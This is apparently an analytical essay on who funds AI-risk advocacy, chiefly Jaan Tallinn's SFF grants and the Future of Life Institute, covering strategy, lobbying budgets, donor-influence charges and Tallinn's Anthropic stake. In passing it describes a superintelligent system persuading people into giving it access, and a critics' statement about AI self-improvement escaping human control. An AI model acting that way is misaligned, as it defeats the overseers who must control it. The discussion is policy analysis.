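Reputation probably matters more to both funders. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to StopAI. The group had cut ties with him and said it remained committed to non-violence, but headlines still named it. In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among those who blamed the language of "doomers". FLI refuses to fund anyone who engages in or incites violence, and the company that administers SFF's grants has threatened permanent bans for much less serious conduct. Both funders would have strong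 reasons to avoid StopAI, whatever they thought of its goal.

A donor who keeps away from protesters can still face this kind of criticism. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two people at MIRI, which Tallinn has funded for many years.

Some donors and lobbyists also think that protests backfire. A legislator who has just met an angry demonstrator may be less willing to meet a policy expert with a similar but smaller request. Protests can also help, because a demand to stop all training makes a transparency law look moderate. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, and studies of earlier movements have found both outcomes. Nobody has measured it for AI, so a donor's view of protests is mostly a political judgment.

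Elmore's attitude towards other people in AI safety can't have helped her raise money from them. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she told effective altruists that working at an AI company was "evil". Many of the field's donors, recommenders and grantees have friends or former colleagues at those companies, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. Their funding of PauseAI suggests that investing in an AI company doesn't stop someone from funding its opponents. But neither has funded PauseAI US through SFF, and PauseAI US is more confrontational than PauseAI towards other safety groups.

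Finally, these groups have been too small to use much money. SFF's method depends on what the next dollar would do, and a group that has just asked the public for €21,000 can't use $1 million quickly, because it would have to hire people, find managers for them and set up proper accounts. This can trap a group, since it can't grow without money and can't justify the money until it has grown. PauseAI's move from stipends to a budget of more than a million dollars will test whether it can grow enough to use the money.

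Some groups may be missing from the lists because they never applied, perhaps because they didn't need to, in ControlAI's case, or didn't want to, in StopAI's. The lists can't confirm whether a missing group was rejected, since SFF doesn't publish the names of unsuccessful applicants.

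## What strategic bets do the grants reflect?

FLI has explained its strategy in pieces, in calls for proposals and interviews, and Tallinn has published a list of the policies he wants. Their grants rest on at least five debatable assumptions: that public pressure moves governments better than quiet advice does; that a ban on superintelligence is a better demand than rules for building AI safely; that a coalition of unions, churches, socialists and nationalists will hold together; that advocates need large sums because the AI companies have them; and that many small grants work better than a single plan. Tallinn's grants depend mainly on the last assumption, and FLI's depend mainly on the other four.

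### The policies Tallinn wants

The restrictive half of Tallinn's priorities consists of controls on large-scale computing and the companies that use it. Data centre certification would require the owners of big facilities to meet safety and security standards before running AI there. Veto committees would let people outside a company block a risky training run or release. Liability laws would make developers pay for the harm they cause. A global off-switch would let governments shut down AI systems everywhere in an emergency.

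Tallinn also wants speed limits, which cap the computing power that goes into AI. For example, if a model needed 10²⁷ calculations to train and the law allowed 10²⁰ a second, training would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Without the limit, a company with enough chips to train ten times faster could finish in about 12 days. The extra time would give the developer and the regulator a chance to notice problems.

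A fixed limit on computing speed becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the number of calculations needed to train a given model halves every year, then after three years the same model could be trained in about two weeks at the legal speed. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict smaller companies and universities.

Aguirre proposed something similar in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues for caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. He would impose the strictest liability on systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, because he thinks that combination makes AI hard to control. The essay is much more specific about enforcement than the Statement on Superintelligence that FLI released later that year.

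According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's priorities guide its assessors, who can still support applications outside them. Some of the 2026 grants fit the priorities closely. Tallinn gave $274,000 to TamperSec for hardware security that would help inspectors verify how people use AI chips, and Moskovitz added $324,000. An off-switch is of little use if the chips' owner can disable it, so this kind of engineering has to come before the policy.

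### Does public pressure work better than quiet advice?

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading elite institutions to take AI risk seriously. They paid to train people who went to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the best example of this approach. The grantmaker, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, has put much more into technical research and policy expertise than into rallying the public. It has also funded fellowships that place AI specialists in congressional offices and government agencies. The argument for this approach is that officials write the details of laws, and they listen to people who know the subject and don't embarrass them.

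It also carries risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project got Tallinn's largest recommendation in 2025, warned that many people in AI safety could become "too cozy with AI companies" and hold back from proposals that would hurt those companies. Quiet work can provoke a backlash too, as in 2023, when Politico portrayed the congressional fellows as a billionaire's network inside Washington.

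FLI thinks pressure from voters is what is missing, as it said in its call for public engagement projects. Its $5.8 million marketing budget in 2025 and its grants for professional organisers follow from this view. Tegmark told the Associated Press in October 2025 that the argument had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and had now gone mainstream.

Tallinn's commitment to advocacy is weaker than his reputation suggests. By a broad count, advocacy received 29% of SFF's 2025 round but only about 11% of Tallinn's money in the 2026 Main Round. Most of that 11% went to the AI Futures Project, PauseAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The count depends on how one classifies groups, but a few borderline cases can't explain so large a fall. Moskovitz gave Palisade Research $1,360,000, nearly three times Tallinn's $482,000, and also helped fund PauseAI. Tallinn's giving therefore differs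 more from Coefficient Giving's than from Moskovitz's.

Political science research offers mixed support for FLI's strategy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups. Business groups and affluent people had substantial influence, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or no independent influence. Critics pointed out that average and affluent Americans want the same thing on most issues, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Still, the study casts doubt on a strategy based on showing senators that 69% of voters agree.

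Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) gives more support to FLI's strategy. It argues that companies win most reliably on technical subjects the public ignores, and that their advantage shrinks once voters pay attention. If Culpepper is right, grants are best spent on drawing public attention to AI risk, because public agreement alone has no effect.

### How worried are voters, and does it affect their votes?

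In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

Almost all of the rise came between late 2022 and the summer of 2023. FLI published its pause letter in that period, but ChatGPT also came out, and tens of millions of people tried it. The letter may have contributed a little. Over the next two years FLI's campaigning grew while the number stayed flat, so the grants can't explain the general unease. But Pew's question covers AI in ordinary life, so concern about superintelligence could have risen without changing the answers.

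A 2025 Gallup survey is fairer than the polls FLI commissioned because its question included a drawback of regulation. It found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. This is good evidence that regulation is popular, but much weaker evidence of support for a ban, which the question didn't mention.

Hardly anyone seems to vote on AI, judging by its low place in David Shor's ranking of voters' issues. A senator who sees both that ranking and the polls showing support for safety rules could reasonably back some of those rules but put no effort into them. FLI's grants for organisers make more sense than its polling for changing this, because calls from a few thousand constituents can influence a senator more than a poll showing that millions are worried.

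### Do warnings about extinction persuade people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common objection that warnings of extinction distract from present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how worried they were.

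In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms, which remained by far the greater concern whichever headlines they saw. This supports FLI's strategy of putting chatbots, children and superintelligence in the same declaration, since one subject doesn't seem to crowd out the other. But participants answered questions only a few minutes after reading a headline, so the results don't show whether they would remember the issue on election day. The experiments also measured worry, which doesn't necessarily lead people to support a ban.

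Movement organisers have noticed what the public worries about most. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some of the videos they support never mention the worst forecasts, and instead explain how fast the technology is improving or how existing systems misbehave. Jeffrey Ladish, the founder of Palisade Research, prefers to be blunt. He practised by telling strangers in bars and taxis that everyone might die, and found that they wanted to hear more. People who chat with strangers in bars are an unusual audience, so a proper comparison of the two styles would be more informative than either anecdote. FLI could run one cheaply through the 30 media projects it already funds.

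### Is a ban a better demand than rules?

FLI argues against relying on safety rules because they work only if somebody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. If nobody does, a company could pass every inspection and still build something it can't control. A ban is also simple enough for an ordinary person to understand. Tegmark often compares superintelligence with human cloning, which scientists condemned and many governments outlawed before anyone had built an industry on it.

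The comparison with human cloning is weaker than it looks. Cloning a person would have made hardly anyone rich, whereas companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing superintelligence. A ban would also have to prohibit something measurable in advance, such as a training run above a certain size, because an inspector can't check whether a system is superintelligent until it exists. In practice, the ban would consist of detailed rules on computing power, and legislators would again have to argue over thresholds.

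So far, legislators have chosen rules. California is the most instructive case because Tallinn funded groups that sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill, although polls showed support for it, and then asked a group of academics for advice. Their 2025 report favoured transparency, and SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed that September, follows much of the report.

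People who prefer quiet expertise can argue that professors and a friendly company achieved what public campaigning hadn't. Campaigners can reply that Newsom would never have asked the professors without the fight over SB 1047. Both are probably partly right, and on either account, neither the Secure AI Project nor Encode can claim the law as the product of an SFF grant. FLI's claim to have shaped the EU's AI Act is uncertain for similar reasons.

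Tallinn can fund groups with different strategies. In 2025 SFF recommended money for MIRI, which wants developers to stop, and for the Secure AI Project, which wants them to publish their safety plans. FLI has less room to hedge because it calls for a ban in its own name. If a legislature offered it a strong licensing law instead, some of its supporters would call accepting it a betrayal.

### Will the coalition last?

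Specialists working alone have already suffered one serious defeat. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. Many experts supported the rule, but few Republican voters did, so revoking it did him almost no political harm.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to stop states regulating AI for up to ten years. Republican governors, state attorneys general, child-safety groups and Steve Bannon had all opposed the measure. The vote is the best evidence that a broad alliance can beat the AI industry, though Trump pursued the same aim as the measure by executive order that December. FLI published its Pro-Human AI Declaration eight months after the vote, so it seems to have joined and organised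 an alliance that was already forming.

Both funders have paid to widen the alliance. FLI has funded union and religious projects. In 2026, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn gave $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that had endorsed the declaration. He also gave $312,000 to the AI Objectives Institute, whose software FLI has paid unions to use.

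Most of the coalition behind the declaration appears to have joined for its own reasons rather than for the funders' money. The Future of Life Institute displays the logos of 42 endorsing organisations on the declaration's website, including its own. At least seven of the others have received money from FLI or been recommended for Tallinn's money through SFF, and ControlAI reportedly has his support too. The other 33, including the large unions and Public Citizen, have no known grant from either funder.

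The coalition behind the declaration may split in a negotiation. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, said that no other issue had Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". But the declaration contains 33 principles, and supporters who agree on the list can still disagree about which ones to trade away. An AI company could offer strong protection for children and actors in exchange for no restrictions on superintelligence, and SAG-AFTRA would have good reason to take that deal. The declaration is less than a year old, and no such offer has tested the coalition yet.

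Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks the large sums going to both camps have polarised the field. She says policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, as the Trump administration does, while civil rights get too little attention. She isn't hostile to the declaration, since her organisation is one of the 42. Her complaint is hard to reconcile with the 99 to 1 vote, but it better fits the events of September 2026, when a Republican president called the warnings a hoax while some Republicans shared a stage with Sanders.

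### Can advocates match the companies' money?

FLI's leaders told Buterin that they had turned to politics partly to counter the large AI companies' lobbying money. The table below shows how FLI's own money compares, but the figures measure different things, so they can't give an exact ratio.

| Spender | Aim | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation | $125 million | Money raised |
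| Build American AI, its advocacy arm | One national AI policy | $10 million | Announced campaign |
| Public First Action | More oversight | $80 million | Money raised, half from Anthropic |
| FLI, Protect What's Human | Safety laws | Up to $8 million | Budget ceiling |
| FLI, federal lobbying | Various bills | About $450,000 | Total reported up to March 2026 |

FLI roughly matches its opponents in issue advertising but is far behind them in elections, where Public First is the main counterweight to Leading the Future. When Public First launched, it hoped to raise at least $50 million, and Anthropic gave it $20 million, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Anthropic later doubled its contribution to about $40 million. The largest sum supporting stricter rules therefore comes partly from a company that FLI won't take money from and whose main product it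 wants to limit.

Leading the Future borrows its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political committee, which spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. Fairshake's advertisements mostly ignored cryptocurrency and attacked or praised candidates on issues local voters cared about, but politicians still understood the message. FLI's efforts to teach the public about superintelligence would not weaken this tactic, because voters who see such an ad never learn that it is connected to AI. Only money for candidates counters it directly, and FLI's charitable status rules that out.

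Build American AI competes with FLI more directly. A marketing agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI as a threat to Americans, according to Pixel Envy's account of a Wired investigation. At that price, the planned budget of FLI's Digital Media Accelerator, $100,000 a month, could buy 20 videos a month.

Advertising money may also achieve less than either side hopes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns in 2018 and found that campaign contact in general elections changed almost nobody's vote. It worked better in primaries and referendums, where voters can't rely on party loyalty, but the effects faded over time. Few voters think of AI as a Republican or Democratic issue yet, which should make them easier to persuade, but ads that ran in March may have lost much of their effect by a November election.

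Some accounts greatly overstate spending on the safety side. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a report claiming that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion, and it named FLI as a recipient of the network's donations. Pixel Envy calls the New York Post's use of that report deceptive. The Post quoted the head of Build American AI without telling readers who funds that group. The $5.9 billion total is also a bad measure of AI advocacy, since Coefficient Giving spends heavily on global health and farm animals. It is known to have given FLI $1.9 million, years ago, when it was called Open Philanthropy.

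### Buterin's objection

Buterin, whose gift funded FLI's strategy, is also a critic of it. In March 2026 he wrote a long post on X to make clear that the gift didn't mean he agreed with FLI's politics, CryptoPotato reported.

His first complaint is that FLI moved away from the broad plan that persuaded him in 2021 and concentrated on cultural and political action. That plan included work on peace and on helping people work out what is true.

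He also thinks coordinated politics with "big money pools" is dangerous because it can provoke a backlash and lead to solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends that. His example was making AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse harmful requests. People would soon find ways around the restrictions, and governments might respond by banning open-source AI or putting one approved company in charge, approaches that he wrote "make the rest of the world your enemy".

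Buterin would rather spend the money on technology that protects people. He had recently committed about $40 million, nearly as much as FLI spent in all of 2025, to research on secure hardware and systems that could improve privacy and cybersecurity.

Vitalik Buterin argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, because some inventions can offset the harm that others do, and profit-seeking companies won't automatically choose those inventions. He was responding to the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted faster technological progress in general and later helped fund Leading the Future. Buterin thanked Tallinn and Nate Soares for their comments on a draft.

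He accepts some regulation. In a later essay, from January 2025, he wrote that slowing down dangerous technology "means passing powerful regulations that may make powerful people upset", as quoted by Bitcoinist. The essay also outlines an emergency measure under which large AI chips would run only while they kept receiving signed permission from international bodies. Withholding that permission could cut the world's AI computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. This is very close to Tallinn's off-switch.

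### FLI's reply

According to Buterin, FLI's answer is that circumstances have changed since he made the gift. In its view, companies are now racing towards AGI and have built up large lobbying funds, so a research charity that stays out of politics will lose. Aguirre has made the case more urgent by warning that superintelligence might be only a year or two away.

If Aguirre is right about the timing, he has a good answer to the proposal to build defences instead. Secure hardware takes years to design, manufacture and install. It also protects mainly against break-ins, and a system more persuasive than people could talk someone into giving it access. Buterin has written that superintelligence could be as little as five years away, so he can't easily dismiss this argument.

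Aguirre's reply does much less to answer the worry about authoritarian results. A limit on computing power needn't affect laptops at first, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. But as training requires less computing power, the regulator has to watch smaller and smaller computers. Open-source models are a problem from the beginning, since nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. A government that strictly enforced FLI's ban would probably forbid the release of the most capable open models, which is one of the outcomes Buterin fears. FLI's grants on the concentration of power would be a natural way to fund the design of a ban that Buterin could accept.

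The choice between politics and protective technology is also less stark than Buterin's post suggests. FLI has already paid for research on secure hardware, and SFF has funded DNA screening for years. FLI could move a few million dollars from advertising to engineering without giving up its campaign.

The backlash he predicted came within months, though its cause is disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Tyler Johnston argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups are promoting much of the hostility. Johnston is not neutral, since he runs a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, but he concedes that the safety movement is well funded and deserves scepticism.

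The companies had strong reasons to fight regulation whatever FLI did. But the spending makes it easy for them to claim that a few rich men are paying for the public's fears. A movement with no large donors would be harder to attack this way, though it might also be too small to be worth attacking.

### Many grants or one plan?

SFF bets on a method of choosing grants more than on a particular policy. The method assumes that no one, including Tallinn, knows which approach to AI risk will work, and that a dozen people backing what excites them will find good projects that a single strategy would miss.

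The evaluators do disagree, and some of their views would be hard to reconcile in a single plan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named nine of the twelve in 2025, including Soares, who would stop all training of general-purpose AI, and Irene Solaiman, who worked on policy at Hugging Face, a company built on sharing AI models openly.

Tallinn keeps some control over which grants he makes. In a 2023 round, he added his own grant to MIT on top of what the process had recommended, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also has control through the Initiative Committee and the weights he gives the recommenders.

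Twelve opinions are also worth less than twelve if people form them in the same places. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. When *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates is only as accurate as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With twelve people and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to 3.75. At 0.5 it falls below two. Nobody has measured the correlation among SFF's recommenders, but many of them read the same websites and know the same researchers. SFF's changing panels and its specialist themed rounds should lower it.

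The usual example of the opposite approach is the American campaign for same-sex marriage. A group of foundations pooled their grants and spent roughly $150 million over 11 years, working with campaigners who chose which states to fight in, and in what order, and changed their message when research showed it wasn't persuading people. The campaign had a clear goal and could lose in one state and try again in another. People who expect superintelligence within a few years may not get a second attempt, which is a reason both to spread the money around and to put somebody in charge of the one law that matters most. SFF's process doesn't give anyone that job.

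## Is the movement independent of its donors?

Critics of the funding behind AI risk advocacy often conflate two charges. The evidence is weak for the first, that a few rich donors manufactured the public's fear of AI. The second, that donors' interests shape what the groups they fund say, is harder to dismiss because Tallinn owns part of the AI company Anthropic and some groups get most of their money from one or two people. However, several groups Tallinn funds have attacked Anthropic by name.

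### The "top down" charge

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and the media, has probably done more than anyone to document the movement's funding. She lists hundreds of organisations that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted, and traces much of their funding to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, who went to prison for fraud. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes her conclusion that the movement is "top down", not grassroots.

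David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, went further in November 2025, writing on X that the public's distrust of AI wasn't organic. He blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", supposedly a $1 billion operation. He cited a survey in which 83% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

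Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied that AI has enormous potential but poses unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than what the billionaires talk about. He added that a risk isn't less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the groups represent anyone besides their donors.

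The Bull Moose Project's 2026 report gave much larger figures. It says a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and, according to Pixel Envy, also counts $37.8 billion in public pledges. It says the donors gave $611 million to candidates, political groups that don't disclose their donors, and AI safety organisations such as FLI. That is only about a tenth of the reported spending.

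The $37.8 billion is almost certainly an estimate of the 80% of their wealth that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter by itbb, gives the same figure for that pledge and describes it as a projection from reported ownership stakes. The founders named no recipients, so the figure is little help in estimating the money available for campaigns. The Bull Moose Project isn't a neutral source either. It shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million.

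Sacks made a more specific charge in September 2026. He had left the White House by then, but his views were still influential there, according to KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a post accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Follow the Power*, a partisan essay by Amuse on X that defends Sacks, reports that the Wall Street Journal published the story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted. The first three people to share his post with a comment worked for Encode, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project. Tallinn has funded Encode and the AI Futures Project through SFF.

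Sacks argued that an existing advocacy network had carried the message to the public, and it probably did help. But newspapers usually get an exclusive by talking to the source beforehand, and people who work on AI policy read one another's posts. The essay also puts the post's views at 123 million in 24 hours, a total that requires a great many people whom SFF has never paid. The essay concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

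### What Weiss-Blatt's map counts

Weiss-Blatt's totals have grown partly because she has changed what she counts. In a post copied in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, she added $665 million for FLI to two earlier estimates, raising them from $500 million and $883 million to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million was the paper value of Buterin's tokens, which brought in closer to $500 million, and FLI had not given most of that money to advocates. If Sacks took his $1 billion figure from these totals, roughly half of it was the paper value of a meme coin.

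In October 2026 she published a new map with a total of $2.879 billion. Its FLI figure is lower and better, but the map still adds together past spending, transfers and projections. The last column below gives a narrower estimate for each funder.

| Funder | Weiss-Blatt's figure | Share of her total | Narrower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $2,034 million | 70.6% | $336 million |
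| FLI network | $486.2 million | 16.9% | $108–289 million |
| SFF | $216 million | 7.5% | $162 million |
| Everyone else | About $143 million | 5.0% | None |

itbb puts Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety research since 2017 at $336 million. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* gives the same number, but a machine writes that site, so it doesn't confirm the figure. The total is probably higher by now. Part of the gap may come from a forecast, since itbb reports that in May 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in grants that year.

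FLI's figure of about $486 million looks like everything it has spent since its founding. Its accounts show spending of $475.0 million from 2021 to 2025, and it spent about $9.4 million from 2015 to 2018, which leaves a plausible $1.8 million for 2019 and 2020. If the figure is total spending, it includes about $197 million that FLI moved to related organisations in 2022 and 2023. It also counts some money twice, because the Lightcone Foundation gave $45.2 million back in 2025 and FLI then spent it. Excluding the transfers leaves $289 million. Also excluding the $180.9 million that went to unidentified recipients in 2022 leaves $108 million.

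The narrower estimate for SFF adds the $145.5 million from its published 2019 to 2025 rounds to the Initiative Committee's $16.6 million in 2024 grants. The other $54 million may be later committee grants or an estimate for the 2026 rounds, whose first results came out after the map.

Coefficient Giving ranks first on either count. Second place depends on the untraced money from 2022. FLI has spent more than SFF has recommended if that money left FLI's group of organisations, but SFF is about 50% ahead if it is still inside. Neither ranking is a ranking of donors, because SFF's total includes small amounts from people other than Tallinn and leaves out his direct gifts.

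All these sums also cover far more than advocacy. The highest estimate of advocates' share of SFF's money in 2025 is 29%. If they had received that share every year, they would have got about $47 million over seven years, which is surely too high because SFF funded few campaigners at first. Leading the Future, the industry's political committee, raised well over twice that amount in a much shorter time. FLI and Tallinn would probably rank higher on a list that counted only public campaigning, since Coefficient Giving prefers research and policy expertise, but no such list exists.

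### Did the money change people's minds?

The survey Sacks quoted is a poor basis for his conclusion, because people in other rich countries gave similar answers. Only 40% of Canadians and 36% of Dutch people thought AI did more good than harm, much the same as Americans. The Netherlands is the home of PauseAI, which relied on small donations until 2026. In 2025 Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries and found that half of Italians, like half of Americans, were more concerned than excited about AI. If grants had created the fear, Americans should be much more worried than Italians, because most of the donors' money goes to American organisations.

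The timing doesn't fit well either. FTX collapsed just before American concern about AI jumped in 2023, and its collapse ended roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants, according to itbb. One of the donors Sacks named had therefore run out of money by the time public concern rose.

Events can move opinion much faster than donors can. According to Mowshowitz, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week of September 2026 as in the whole year before. That week followed Coxon's resignation and a summer of hacking incidents. In the same polling, more voters expected AI to cause widespread job losses (80%) than thought it could threaten humanity's survival. Tallinn and Moskovitz have spent much more on the threat to survival than on job losses.

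The donors do have influence, but much more over which remedies people hear about than over whether people are uneasy about AI. A voter can come to distrust AI after using a chatbot or losing a job, but is unlikely to think of prohibiting superintelligence without hearing the idea from someone else, and FLI has funded much of the advocacy for it. Weiss-Blatt's claim would be easy to defend if it were narrowed to say that a small circle of donors sets much of the agenda.

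### Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million (Pokk, 2021, *Jaan Tallinn vedas 124 miljoni dollari suurust investeerimisringi*). Moskovitz also took part. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts the company's value in that round at $623 million, while the data firm PitchBook puts it at about $461 million, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. All the investors together bought between 17% and 27% of Anthropic, depending on which valuation is right and whether it includes the new money.

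Tallinn's portion of that isn't public. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* credits him with the whole $124 million, but other investors certainly took part in the round he led. His stake has since shrunk as the company issued new shares. Tallinn told Äripäev that several later rounds had considerably diluted the holding of Metaplanet, his investment company.

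In a made-up example, he buys 5% of the company, and each of ten later rounds gives 8% of it to new investors. He is left with

5% × 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 2.2%.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, so a 2.2% stake would be worth about $33 billion. Press estimates of Tallinn's possible gain also run to tens of billions of dollars, but he may have sold some of his shares, and he declined to comment. Even a 0.5% stake would be worth $7.5 billion, more than 50 times what he reported giving away from 2021 to 2024. Äripäev's 2024 rich list valued his entire fortune at €474 million.

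People familiar with Tallinn's investment in Anthropic told CNBC that he saw it as a way to support a company that put safety first, and that he didn't expect a profit, NDTV Profit reports. This is credible, since Anthropic had no product in 2021 and its founders had left OpenAI over safety. By 2023 he had doubts, telling Semafor that a safety-focused company was good to have but that funding one was also a form of proliferation. Tallinn has invested in more than 100 technology companies, according to Longterm Wiki, though Anthropic must now be by far his largest holding.

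According to itbb, which gives no source, Tallinn is also an observer on Anthropic's board and so would be able to attend meetings but not vote. Investors usually lose observer rights when a company lists its shares, so even if he held the seat, he may no longer have it.

### Does the stake affect his grants?

Tallinn might be suspected of going easy on Anthropic, or of favouring regulation because it would hurt Anthropic's competitors more, in which case his grants would also serve his financial interests. Sacks made the second accusation against Anthropic itself in October 2025, when he described its warnings as a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. They and their investors could still profit from those beliefs.

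Tallinn's policy list doesn't seem designed to protect his investment in Anthropic. Its veto committees, speed limits and global off-switch would all threaten the company's revenue. He gave PauseAI more than $1 million in 2026, and PauseAI wants Anthropic to stop training its best models. Liron Shapira, one of SFF's recommenders that year, had already said in a debate quoted by Albergotti that Anthropic were arguably the "biggest offenders" at making the safety problem look solvable.

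Tallinn's grants to organisations that judge Anthropic are a better reason for concern. itbb names him as the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on how they manage risk. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on projects that include the ratings method, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. But it has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to about 1.7, which is decent evidence that Tallinn doesn't buy good marks. Even so, an investor in a drug company who paid for tests of its drugs would have to disclose the connection, whatever the results.

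METR has a similar problem. It tests unreleased Anthropic models, and in 2026 SFF recommended that METR receive about $2.2 million of Tallinn's money. FLI, where Tallinn is a director, also publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade Anthropic. Anthropic has ranked first, but with no grade above a C+.

Tallinn handles the conflict mostly by being open about his investment in Anthropic and letting SFF's recommenders make the first choice of grants, but he makes the final decision on the amounts. Having Moskovitz fund the groups that test Anthropic instead wouldn't solve the problem, because he was an early investor too. SFF could easily mark grants to organisations that evaluate a company its donors partly own.

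### FLI's rules on donors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has stricter rules about companies than about people. It says it accepts nothing from Big Tech or from companies trying to build AGI, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. It also says that Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. He publicly objected to FLI's politics and FLI refused to change course, which is good evidence for this.

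The rule covers money from companies but not from their shareholders, so it doesn't stop FLI from accepting donations from Tallinn. It may not cover FLI's investments either. The Lightcone Foundation, which now funds nearly all of FLI's work, held most of its assets in publicly traded securities at the end of 2022. If these were ordinary index funds, FLI's budget depends slightly on the share prices of Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia.

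In 2026 FLI reworded its account of Tallinn's role. It had previously stated that donors did not influence its positions, with the exception of Tallinn, who has been on the board since the start. The current version describes him as one of five directors, subject to the board's ordinary conflict-of-interest rules, and says that "no other donor" influences its positions. The new wording sounds better, but the word "other" still makes Tallinn an exception. It is also more informative, because readers might have assumed he had more than one vote in five.

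A conflict-of-interest policy normally asks directors to declare an interest and stay out of the decisions it affects. If FLI applies that strictly, Tallinn should take no part when the board discusses Anthropic. But a ban on superintelligence would affect Anthropic more than almost anything else FLI could support, and excluding him from decisions about it would exclude him from most of FLI's work. The conflict would remain under such a policy unless Tallinn sold his shares or left the board.

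### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, one of the funded groups, criticized Anthropic around the time of its share sale, when it had a good opportunity to hold back. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, it published the MisAnthropic Statement, a short text whose central sentence is "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 people signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

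The signatories' main argument is that Anthropic is racing to be first to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves, while warning that it could escape human control. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* cites Anthropic's filing for the share sale, which presented Claude's help in building the next Claude as a "virtuous cycle" and a potential competitive advantage. It also notes that in February Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety adds that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

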